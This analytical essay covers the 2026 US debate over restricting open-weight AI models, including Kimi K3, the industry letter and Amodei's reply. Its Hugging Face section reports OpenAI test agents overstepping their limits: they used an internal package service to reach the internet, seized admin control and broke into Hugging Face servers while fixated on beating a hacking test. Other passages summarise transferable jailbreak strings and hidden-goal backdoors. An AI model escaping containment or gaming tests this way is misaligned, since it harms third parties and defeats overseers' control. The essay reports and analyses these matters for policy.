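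The fear spread after the order. A Hacker News commenter guessed that the next major DeepSeek model would be illegal to download. Lambert (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, called the order "a one-way door". Five days later, Lambert and Xu (2026) published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an appeal to readers outside the industry that several media outlets had turned down. LeCun told his UN audience that banning open-source AI would be extremely dangerous for democracy. He thought people greatly overstated the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in the same speech he named coding as one of only two areas where language models are really clever, and the government's concern about Fable 5 was what it could do with code.

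Advocates made two arguments against extending the June reasoning to open models. Ng and LeCun denied that Fable 5 was especially dangerous. Delangue accepted that some closed models deserved scrutiny but said open ones were different, because the most dangerous abilities were in the closed laboratories, anyone could examine an open model directly, and smaller organisations made most open models. The Information reported that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, was urging the administration to regulate open models more lightly because they were less advanced.

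The argument that open models are weaker holds only while they remain so. The Information cited a Wall Street Journal report that models from companies such as Z.ai already matched Mythos in some cybersecurity abilities. Advocates also undercut the argument when they were selling open models to customers. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report put the performance gap with the leading closed systems at just 3%, whereas Ball had felt in March that the gap was growing. Delangue's point about examination is more durable, although an open model can't be withdrawn if a test finds a dangerous ability after release. His point about small organisations holds for most of the models on his site, but not for Alibaba's.

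Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, told a reporter that if governments consider models at the level of Mythos dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. Most of the American debate had ignored this possibility, though Ball had also doubted that Beijing would pay for frontier models and then give them away. Chinese restrictions would hurt open models more than an American ban would, because Chinese companies supplied most of the strong ones. They would also thwart countries that planned to escape dependence on Washington by downloading those models. On July 12, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) described the most serious test yet of open-source AI, but it focused mainly on policy in Washington.

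### How many developers share these views

The people quoted most often have a stake in the outcome. Lambert's employer builds open models, Delangue's company hosts them, LeCun is promoting Tapestry, and Gurley's former firm invested in several open-source businesses. They may still be right, and they know the subject far better than most people. But their statements only show which arguments were circulating, not how many developers accepted them.

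Forum posts are skewed in a different way, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write them. The post about a blockade on knowledge had one point on Hacker News. Kew's article, which he drafted with an AI tool, had drawn no comments. The longer Hacker News discussion is more informative, mainly because its participants disagreed so much.

Two surveys reached larger groups of developers, but neither reported a question about the government's restrictions. SlashData surveyed more than 950 developers for Mozilla, and Keenable dates the fieldwork to May, before the June order. The developers chose models mainly for cost and privacy, but licensing terms mattered to 31% and ownership to 26%. So a substantial minority already cared about control when Fable 5 disappeared, although Mozilla is a committed advocate of open models and its respondents may lean the same way. While 79% used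 open models, only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData attributed the gap more to a shortage of tools and support than to the quality of the models.

For *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed more than 1,000 engineers who build with AI. Only 5% said that whether a model was open or closed was a primary consideration. They cared most about quality, then about how well a model handled multi-step tasks, then about cost. Just 20% put reliability among their top three concerns, but the question was about ordinary outages as much as anything, and engineers who tolerate an hour's downtime might feel differently about a government order. About 45% used open-weight models, and more than nine in ten of those also used closed models.

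## July 2026: Kimi K3, talk of a ban and the industry letter

By early July the government had dropped its controls on Fable 5, and people who build open models were worrying about what it would do next. Officials had shown they would take a strong closed model off the market, and open models, which nobody could withdraw after release, were approaching the same level. In his July 12 essay, Lambert argued that earlier campaigns against open-source AI had been mostly talk, whereas this time the government had already acted against comparable closed models.

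### Lambert's six-month forecast

Lambert based his predictions on reports that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models. He expected the order to cover only Chinese models and only government use at first, then lead to further restrictions. He thought the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months because open models had trailed closed ones by a fairly steady interval, so one should pass that level by then. He also expected officials to raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their owners lobby better.

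Lambert thought people were confusing a dispute about distillation with the harder question of what to do when an open model matches Mythos. He called the distillation dispute largely a campaign of regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to make rules that protect it from competitors. Anthropic had written blog posts and letters to lawmakers about Chinese companies that trained on Claude's answers. Lambert complained that Anthropic offered little technical evidence and always attached a policy recommendation. The accused companies make many of the strongest open models, so punishing them would remove much of Anthropic's cheapest competition. It would also hurt American firms that host and adapt those models, because their products depend on regular improvements.

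Lambert also thought Anthropic was being inconsistent, because a company with models so powerful that nobody should publish anything similar ought to be able to keep distillers out of its own API. According to PPC Land, a footnote to Amodei's later statement partly answers this by saying that Anthropic often cannot identify distillers' accounts until they have already collected a lot of data, and that distillers keep creating fake ones. This is plausible, since a single distillation query can look like any other. But the difficulty of catching distillers also supports Lambert's wider point that closed access is less secure than people assume. He noted that a Discord group had got into Mythos while it was still in its most limited trial.

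Lambert also argued that an American ban would fail unless China adopted one too. Attackers could still download the banned model, while American companies and researchers who obeyed the law would lose it. The ban would miss harmful users rather than displace them. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that none was close.

He suggested solving this by having an American company publish an equally strong model, which would stop people treating open weights as a Chinese problem. He also suggested that everyone outside the frontier laboratories form a coalition to lobby for open models. The coalition formed within two weeks, prompted by a Chinese release.

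### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, four days after Lambert's essay. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the others tested, including all three that Lambert had named. By the company's own measurements, an open model had therefore passed his threshold almost at once.

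Outside assessments were a little more mixed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, also by Lambert, estimated that closed American models' lead had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at coding tasks as the best public models of early 2026. He also noticed that it used a lot of tokens, so it might not be as cheap as its price suggested.

The tests most relevant to the government measured hacking ability. On July 23 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached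 step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

These results suggest that an attacker who lost access to a frontier closed model and switched to K3 would be considerably less capable. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer could not do. K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks.

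Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few individual attackers own that much hardware, so many would have to rent computing power or use a copy hosted by someone else. Lambert's claim that bad actors could very easily use a banned model is therefore less convincing for the largest models. An American ban could remove the American hosts, though hosts in other countries would remain.

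K3 also offers some evidence about why Chinese companies give weights away. Ball thought the Chinese government allowed it mainly because the leadership did not take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously enough, but he guessed that a lack of computing power to serve customers also played a minor role. Scientific American reported that demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days and forced the company to stop taking new subscribers. Moonshot had already promised the weights by then, so it was not reacting to the overload, but it may well have expected one. If Ball is right about the shortage, American chip controls unintentionally contributed to the release of more open models, which is the second link of the displacement argument.

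### What officials considered

The Trump administration had considered limiting Chinese open models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about slowing innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

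The chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5 on an industrial scale. He said the company had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had reached restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and again from July 1, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before it announced K3. Distillation late in training could still have helped, but Lambert and Ball doubted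 that it explained much of K3's ability.

Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open development. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this as a way to punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) made the related criticism that the alleged wrongs, fraudulent access and smuggled chips, had nothing to do with publishing weights.

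For an American business that uses Kimi, the distinction might not matter much. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions on Moonshot might make that agreement illegal, in which case large American hosts could no longer lawfully offer K3, even though the weights would still be on people's machines.

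### Ball and the use of official warnings

In March, Dean Ball called open weights an "insurance policy". He joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures in early July. The day after Moonshot's announcement, he posted six observations about K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. The fifth observation started a quarrel with the entrepreneur Will Manidis and others about whether officials should discourage Chinese models through warnings.

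Ball guessed that the administration would eventually realise its "best strategy" was to create a lot of regulatory risk around Chinese open models, which would not require a ban. Agencies could warn, for example, that the models might contain backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker), and regulated businesses would stay away. He wrote that such a warning "needn't be that well justified". He added that the government probably should not scare the big cloud companies into dropping the models, because start-ups would then go to "sketchier providers".

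David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, treated the post as a confession. He accused closed companies of pursuing regulatory capture and called it unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a competitive weapon. Ball replied that he had not been advocating the policy, and OpenAI said his comments did not represent its position.

The wording supports Ball. He began the passage with "I would guess" and ended it by saying he assumed officials would do some version of this. In the same post, he said he might be comfortable with open weights for models that added as little risk as K3. Truth on the Market, which criticised him on other points, also read the passage as a prediction. But the suspicion is understandable. Between those two phrases, Ball explained how to carry out the policy well and raised no objection to poorly supported warnings, and he worked for a company that would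 benefit from them.

The forecast was fairly well informed. Three days later, Axios quoted a source who described a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Another source described a push to publicise possible backdoors. Truth on the Market objected that such warnings would be protectionism without the evidence that a normal trade complaint requires. Ball, an employee of a closed company, also summed up the displacement argument well in the comment about sketchier providers.

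Ball also argued that cheap open models reduce what closed companies can charge, so those companies have less to reinvest and look less valuable to investors. He therefore called open weights "inherently decelerationist" and feared that governments would end up paying for AI development. Lambert accepted the economic argument but welcomed slower investment at the frontier, because more businesses would be able to use AI and the leading laboratories would have less power. In the same essay he called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones. So Lambert, one of the best-known defenders of open weights, did not want the world's most capable model to be open, at least if it was far ahead of the rest.

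### The letter, claim by claim

Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the White House on July 22 not to ban Chinese open models and to use targeted safeguards instead, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Two days later, larger companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It doesn't mention China or Moonshot, and presents open weights as the successor to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet.

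They first argue for access, saying that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Amodei does not either.

The signatories also argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. K3's first day supports this only in part. Willison found seven companies offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, but most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One day is too short to judge, and the cost of running such a large model may have left little room for discounts. The licence also gives Moonshot some control over its largest competitors in hosting.

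Their third claim is that customers gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider. This is the narrowest form of the concentration argument and probably the easiest to defend. It applies best to models that a customer can afford to run on its own hardware. A company that needs 64 accelerators for K3 will often rent them, though it can still switch to another provider.

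The claim about safety, which includes the warning about single points of failure, is the most ambitious. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and later incidents would test the claim further. The signatories also argue that many outside researchers can find and repair faults in an open model, as programmers do with open-source software. Seger and colleagues questioned this comparison in 2023, partly because attackers can keep using a faulty version.

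The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control after release, and that people cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength to detect and rehearse attacks. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws. The signatories do not mention biological weapons, for which the argument is much weaker.

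The signatories end the letter by asking the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. The word "premature" implies that some restriction might eventually be justified, but the signatories do not say what evidence would justify it. They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so waiting for a demonstrated harm means acting after the release that caused it.

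### Who signed and what they stood to gain

Twenty-five companies and groups signed the letter at first, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 names a few days after publication, and Willison counted 235 by August 2. A later version has about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX and Lambert's company, Interconnects AI.

Nearly every large signatory had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its biggest customers among the closed laboratories are trying to build their own, according to Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Amazon and Microsoft can rent out computing power whether customers run open or closed models. Replit, which makes coding tools, buys models from others. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure",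 which everyone would welcome given how much companies were spending.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because it would lose customers to cheap open models and the New York Times reported that both it and Anthropic had pushed for limits on Chinese rivals. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models a company may offer, having just experienced this with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also publishes some open models. And the letter committed it to little, because a company can oppose sweeping restrictions on open weights and still want action against Moonshot. OpenAI told the newspaper that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

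The number of signatories is better evidence of demand for open models than of their safety. The chip sellers, cloud companies and software firms on the list all buy, sell or build on AI models, and most would bear only a small share of the losses if a published model helped someone cause a disaster. Their commercial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and because they compete over many things, their interests differ enough that their agreement is some evidence for it.

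The letter's omission of China also drew criticism. In *America's NIMBY Problem*, a Hudson Institute article, Sobolik called the letter a "lifeline" for Chinese companies just as officials were preparing to act against them. In *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Xi Jinping had made a similar case for openness in Shanghai a week earlier. The similarity made it harder to present open weights as a purely American cause while the best ones were Chinese, though it does not refute the letter.

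### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's answer on July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and argued that a ban would not help with either of the dangers that most concern him.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or domestic repression. Neither American businesses' use of Chinese models nor the public release of weights affects this danger. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well carry more risk here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American companies from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American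 businesses. Lambert had made almost the same point two weeks earlier.

Amodei proposed three other measures:

- The United States should refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. He argued that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American models without them.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
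- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to improper distillation. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid vaccines. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

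Amodei has the better argument on biology. The letter's case depends on defenders responding as fast as attackers, and he gives a specific reason why they could not. His example does not show that any existing open model is dangerous in this way, and he did not claim that it did.

Amodei's testing proposal could be much harder for open models to meet even if it treated them the same as closed ones, a problem he partly acknowledged. A company whose closed model fails a test can add a filter, monitor its customers and try again. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove a filter, so an open model might have to pass without one. Amodei mentioned research that may help, including work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. He also said that testing would have to be global, with China taking part. Without China, his objection to a ban also applies to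 his own proposal. If Moonshot published an untested model, the United States could only forbid Americans to use it, and attackers would ignore the prohibition.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before it could be sold in the United States. This rule would be fairer than a ban based on nationality and, unlike a ban, would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to submit to testing.

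Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of Drupal, a widely used open-source program for running websites, proposed that the government should need clear evidence of two things before blocking any release: that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel. The second condition turns the displacement argument into a legal standard. As of July, he had seen no public evidence that an open model met the first condition, but he expected one to do so eventually. Under Amodei's plan, a developer could not release a capable model until it had been through the tests. Both plans need good evidence about dangerous abilities, but when that evidence is unclear,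 the Drupal founder's test would allow the release and Amodei's plan would hold it back.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics had made this charge against Anthropic for years, but in July it became more specific. Sacks wrote on July 19 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that those labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Amodei accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal.

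The public record does not support the charge as Sacks made it, at least for Anthropic. Amodei gave detailed reasons against a ban while some officials wanted one. The claim about repeated visits comes from an anonymous source who did not name the companies involved.

Lambert's version is stronger because it concerns effects. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation are also its main open-weight competitors. If the government blacklists them for distillation, American customers could lose much the same models as under a ban, whatever Anthropic intended. Amodei asked for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" without saying whether they should include blacklisting. That leaves his position unclear, but it does not show that his security concerns are insincere. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic had also asked for rules that would bind the company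 itself, including a regulator to screen advanced models before release.

By late July the coalition seemed to have won the immediate fight. The New York Times reported that the administration had backed away from bans and sanctions for the time being and would focus on making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no tough measures before Xi's visit in September, which left Lambert's six-month forecast unresolved.

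### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, the day after Amodei's reply, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown now.

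Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, Ball and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's count that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had paused OpenAI's training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and now thought the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

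The statement matters to both arguments, although it does not mention open weights. Any tool for pacing development would have to apply to Moonshot and Alibaba as well as to OpenAI, or others would overtake the companies that slowed down. Published weights make this harder, because other developers can keep improving a model after its creator has stopped. OpenAI said it hoped to work on the problem with "the open-source community" as well as other laboratories.

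People who worry about concentrated power object that a body able to slow AI development everywhere would itself have a great deal of control over it. According to Mowshowitz, some critics called even preparing for such a body a step towards international tyranny. He thought they were ignoring the difference between having an option and using it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, complained that the statement was too mild, since many experts think AI might destroy civilisation.

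OpenAI supported both the July 24 letter and this statement within a few days. The two are compatible because a company can want today's open models to stay available and also want a way to slow down more powerful ones. They would conflict once an open model reached the level at which the employees wanted to slow down. Ball and Lambert both believe that open weights reduce investment in frontier models. If they are right, open weights already slow frontier development a little, without any agreement between governments.

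## July to November 2026: does closed control concentrate risk?

When the companies behind the July letter warned about single points of failure, they had a recent example in the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has full safeguards. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Their only access to the internet was through an internal service that supplied software packages.

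OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21. In a longer technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to May, when agents doing other tasks began using the package service to leave each other notes. By May 26 some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

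The next day, agents began using the same service to get out again, through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers between July 11 and 13, using login credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They also read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

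Hugging Face detected the intruders, removed them and announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruders had reached its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, but the company did not realise that its models were probably the intruders until July 20, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. The intruders had first run code on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier.

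### Why the investigators used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and wanted AI to help reconstruct what they had done. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

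The investigators switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face didn't say why it chose a Chinese model over an American one, but it needed a capable model that no provider could block, and the strongest open models in July were Chinese.

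Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they are attacked. It also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. That seems right, because a provider can make exceptions for defenders it has checked. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access. But many companies will not have applied to such a programme before they need it, and defenders who use a hosted model still have to send it sensitive data.

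Within days, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which cited the case as evidence that defenders need open models and also warned about concentrated power, according to Begeek's *Nvidia pousse les gouvernements à protéger l’IA ouverte* (2026). The case supports the claim about defenders fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that they need open models at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it trailed the best closed models.

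### What the case says for and against closed control

Closed control was most useful after the break-in. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down its work with the prototype's model family and locked away the weights, except for one little-used version that it found on July 29. If the prototype had been an open-weight model, other people could have kept running it without safeguards. OpenAI also says that the safeguards it uses for paying customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it is plausible because the test was designed to exclude those safeguards.

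Closed control failed several times before the break-in. OpenAI employs many security specialists and had a working monitoring system, yet the test continued after the alert in June. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The victim, a much smaller company, detected the intrusion first.

Outsiders also had to wait for an explanation from OpenAI. Two days after the disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published a detailed account and brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior.

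Delangue concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a point about secrecy, because Hugging Face could have watched for this kind of attack if it had known in June what OpenAI's staff knew. But broad access to AI would not have kept the agents inside their test. A developer that plans to publish its model weights also has to test the model first, and that model could escape in the same way. The break-in is therefore good evidence that laboratories need outside scrutiny of their internal tests, but weaker evidence that they should publish the models they are testing.

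### One provider or ten

People who fear dependence on a few companies and people who fear misuse can both be right, because they fear different events. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose everyone relies on one AI provider, which has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and cutting off all users at once. Now suppose instead that ten providers each serve a tenth of users, each has the same 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent. In either case, an average of 5% of users lose access each year. But with ten providers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, and the chance that at least half of them fail is about one in 16,000.

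Suppose instead that each provider has a 5% chance of letting someone misuse its model disastrously, and that one such case is enough. The chance that at least one of the ten allows such misuse is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| | One provider | Ten independent providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of users who lose access | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that everyone loses access | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
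| Chance of at least one disastrous misuse | 5% | about 40% |

The 40% depends on each small provider being as risky as the single large one. This is reasonable if the danger comes from the provider itself, through a careless test or stolen weights. Every extra laboratory that tests hacking models, for example, is another place from which one could escape. It is less reasonable if the danger comes from malicious customers. If each of the ten providers has a tenth of them, its risk might be about 0.5%, and the total would again be roughly 5%. However, malicious customers would probably choose the provider with the weakest safeguards, so the total risk might depend mostly on that provider.

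Unlike ten competing services, open weights stay available. If a published model carries a 5% chance of disaster each year, the chance over ten years is also about 40%. The owner of a closed model who sees warning signs in the first year can withdraw it. But the yearly risk from a published model might fall as defenders adapt and use it themselves.

### Where independence fails

Real providers share suppliers, methods and governments, so their failures are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event that stops all ten providers, and each provider's total risk stays at 5%. The chance that everyone loses access rises from one in ten trillion to about 1%. If the same pattern applied to misuse, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 40% to about 34%, because fewer failures would happen separately. If all ten always failed together, both risks would be the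 same as with one provider.

A government order is the most obvious shared cause, as the June restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI suggested. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to formalise this kind of power, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it.

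A switch like that could limit a disaster involving a closed model. It would also let one official turn off every major American provider. It would not affect copies of open weights outside the developer's control. The bill might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because its reporting duty excludes events during structured testing.

Models from different companies can also share technical faults. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models ignore their safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models from other companies, with a success rate of about 88% on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2. They suggested that the attacks might have worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's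 answers. If so, distillation may copy weaknesses along with abilities. The models they tested are now very old, so the figures matter less than the fact that one attack could work on several companies' products.

Different models' ordinary mistakes also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that checks one supplier's model with another's therefore gets less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

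### AI and the seizure of power

The OpenAI break-in was an accident. Some researchers worry more about people who control advanced AI and deliberately use it to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone staging a coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this might happen, and open weights would affect each differently.

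A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Open weights do little to prevent this and might make it easier. A company's refusal to supply a model, like Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, is a fairly weak protection while other companies are willing to sell. But a government with a good enough open-weight model doesn't need any company's consent, because it can fine-tune the model to obey.

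The leaders of an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty to themselves. The model might pass every safety test, go into use across government and the armed forces, and help its makers only when they needed it. Open weights could be quite useful here, because outsiders could look for the hidden loyalty. In a similar test at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send the model questions failed.

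The experiment involved one model and four teams, so its result is only suggestive. The successful teams relied partly on the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish. Inspecting a published model also helps only if the government is running that same version, because a company could publish a clean model and install an altered one.

The remaining danger is that a few people inside a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion or planning. Jeremy Howard made a similar argument against licensing in 2023. Open weights reduce this advantage because rivals, journalists and courts can use something nearly as good. Whether a model a few months behind is close enough depends on how fast the best models are improving. If AI came to do most AI research and progress became ten times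 faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

The published comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's prototype only because it had attacked someone. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the company described the prototype as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How far computing power limits what open weights can do

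Someone who wants to use AI as an army, a civil service or a research team needs to run many copies of it. Suppose a security agency has enough chips to run a million copies of a model, and a newspaper has enough to run a thousand. Publishing the model's weights would give both the same quality of worker, but the agency would still have a thousand times as many.

Chips are also hard to get. Lambert (2026) wrote in November in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that start-ups hosting open models were struggling to buy enough chips because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. Hosts that had chips therefore did not need to compete much on price. He still thinks open models could eventually make AI a cheap commodity, but considers that a long way off. Until then, he expects closed laboratories with large, efficient data centres to have the advantage.

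Open weights would probably delay a seizure of power that relied on exclusive access to a model. The delay could be valuable if legislatures, courts or rival companies used it to organise. Open weights might also help outsiders discover a model's secret loyalty. They would do little to stop a leader who had a loyal AI workforce and most of the chips. But they could give useful tools to plotters who do not run an AI company or a government, and nobody could cut off those plotters' access.

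Davidson and colleagues recommend several protections that do not require publishing weights. AI companies should enforce rules against this kind of misuse, let auditors look for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments should limit how officials may use advanced AI and buy it for critical systems from more than one supplier. A legislature, for instance, might get the same model as the president. This would reduce exclusive access without also equipping terrorists, but it depends on the company or government continuing to cooperate, which would not be necessary for a group that had its own copy of the weights.

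Power could also shift without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could slowly lose influence even if nobody plans it and every model does what its owner wants. Open weights would not obviously help, because although more people could own a model, competition from cheap models might also replace workers sooner. People would need a share of the income from AI and a vote that still counts, and downloading a model would not give them either.

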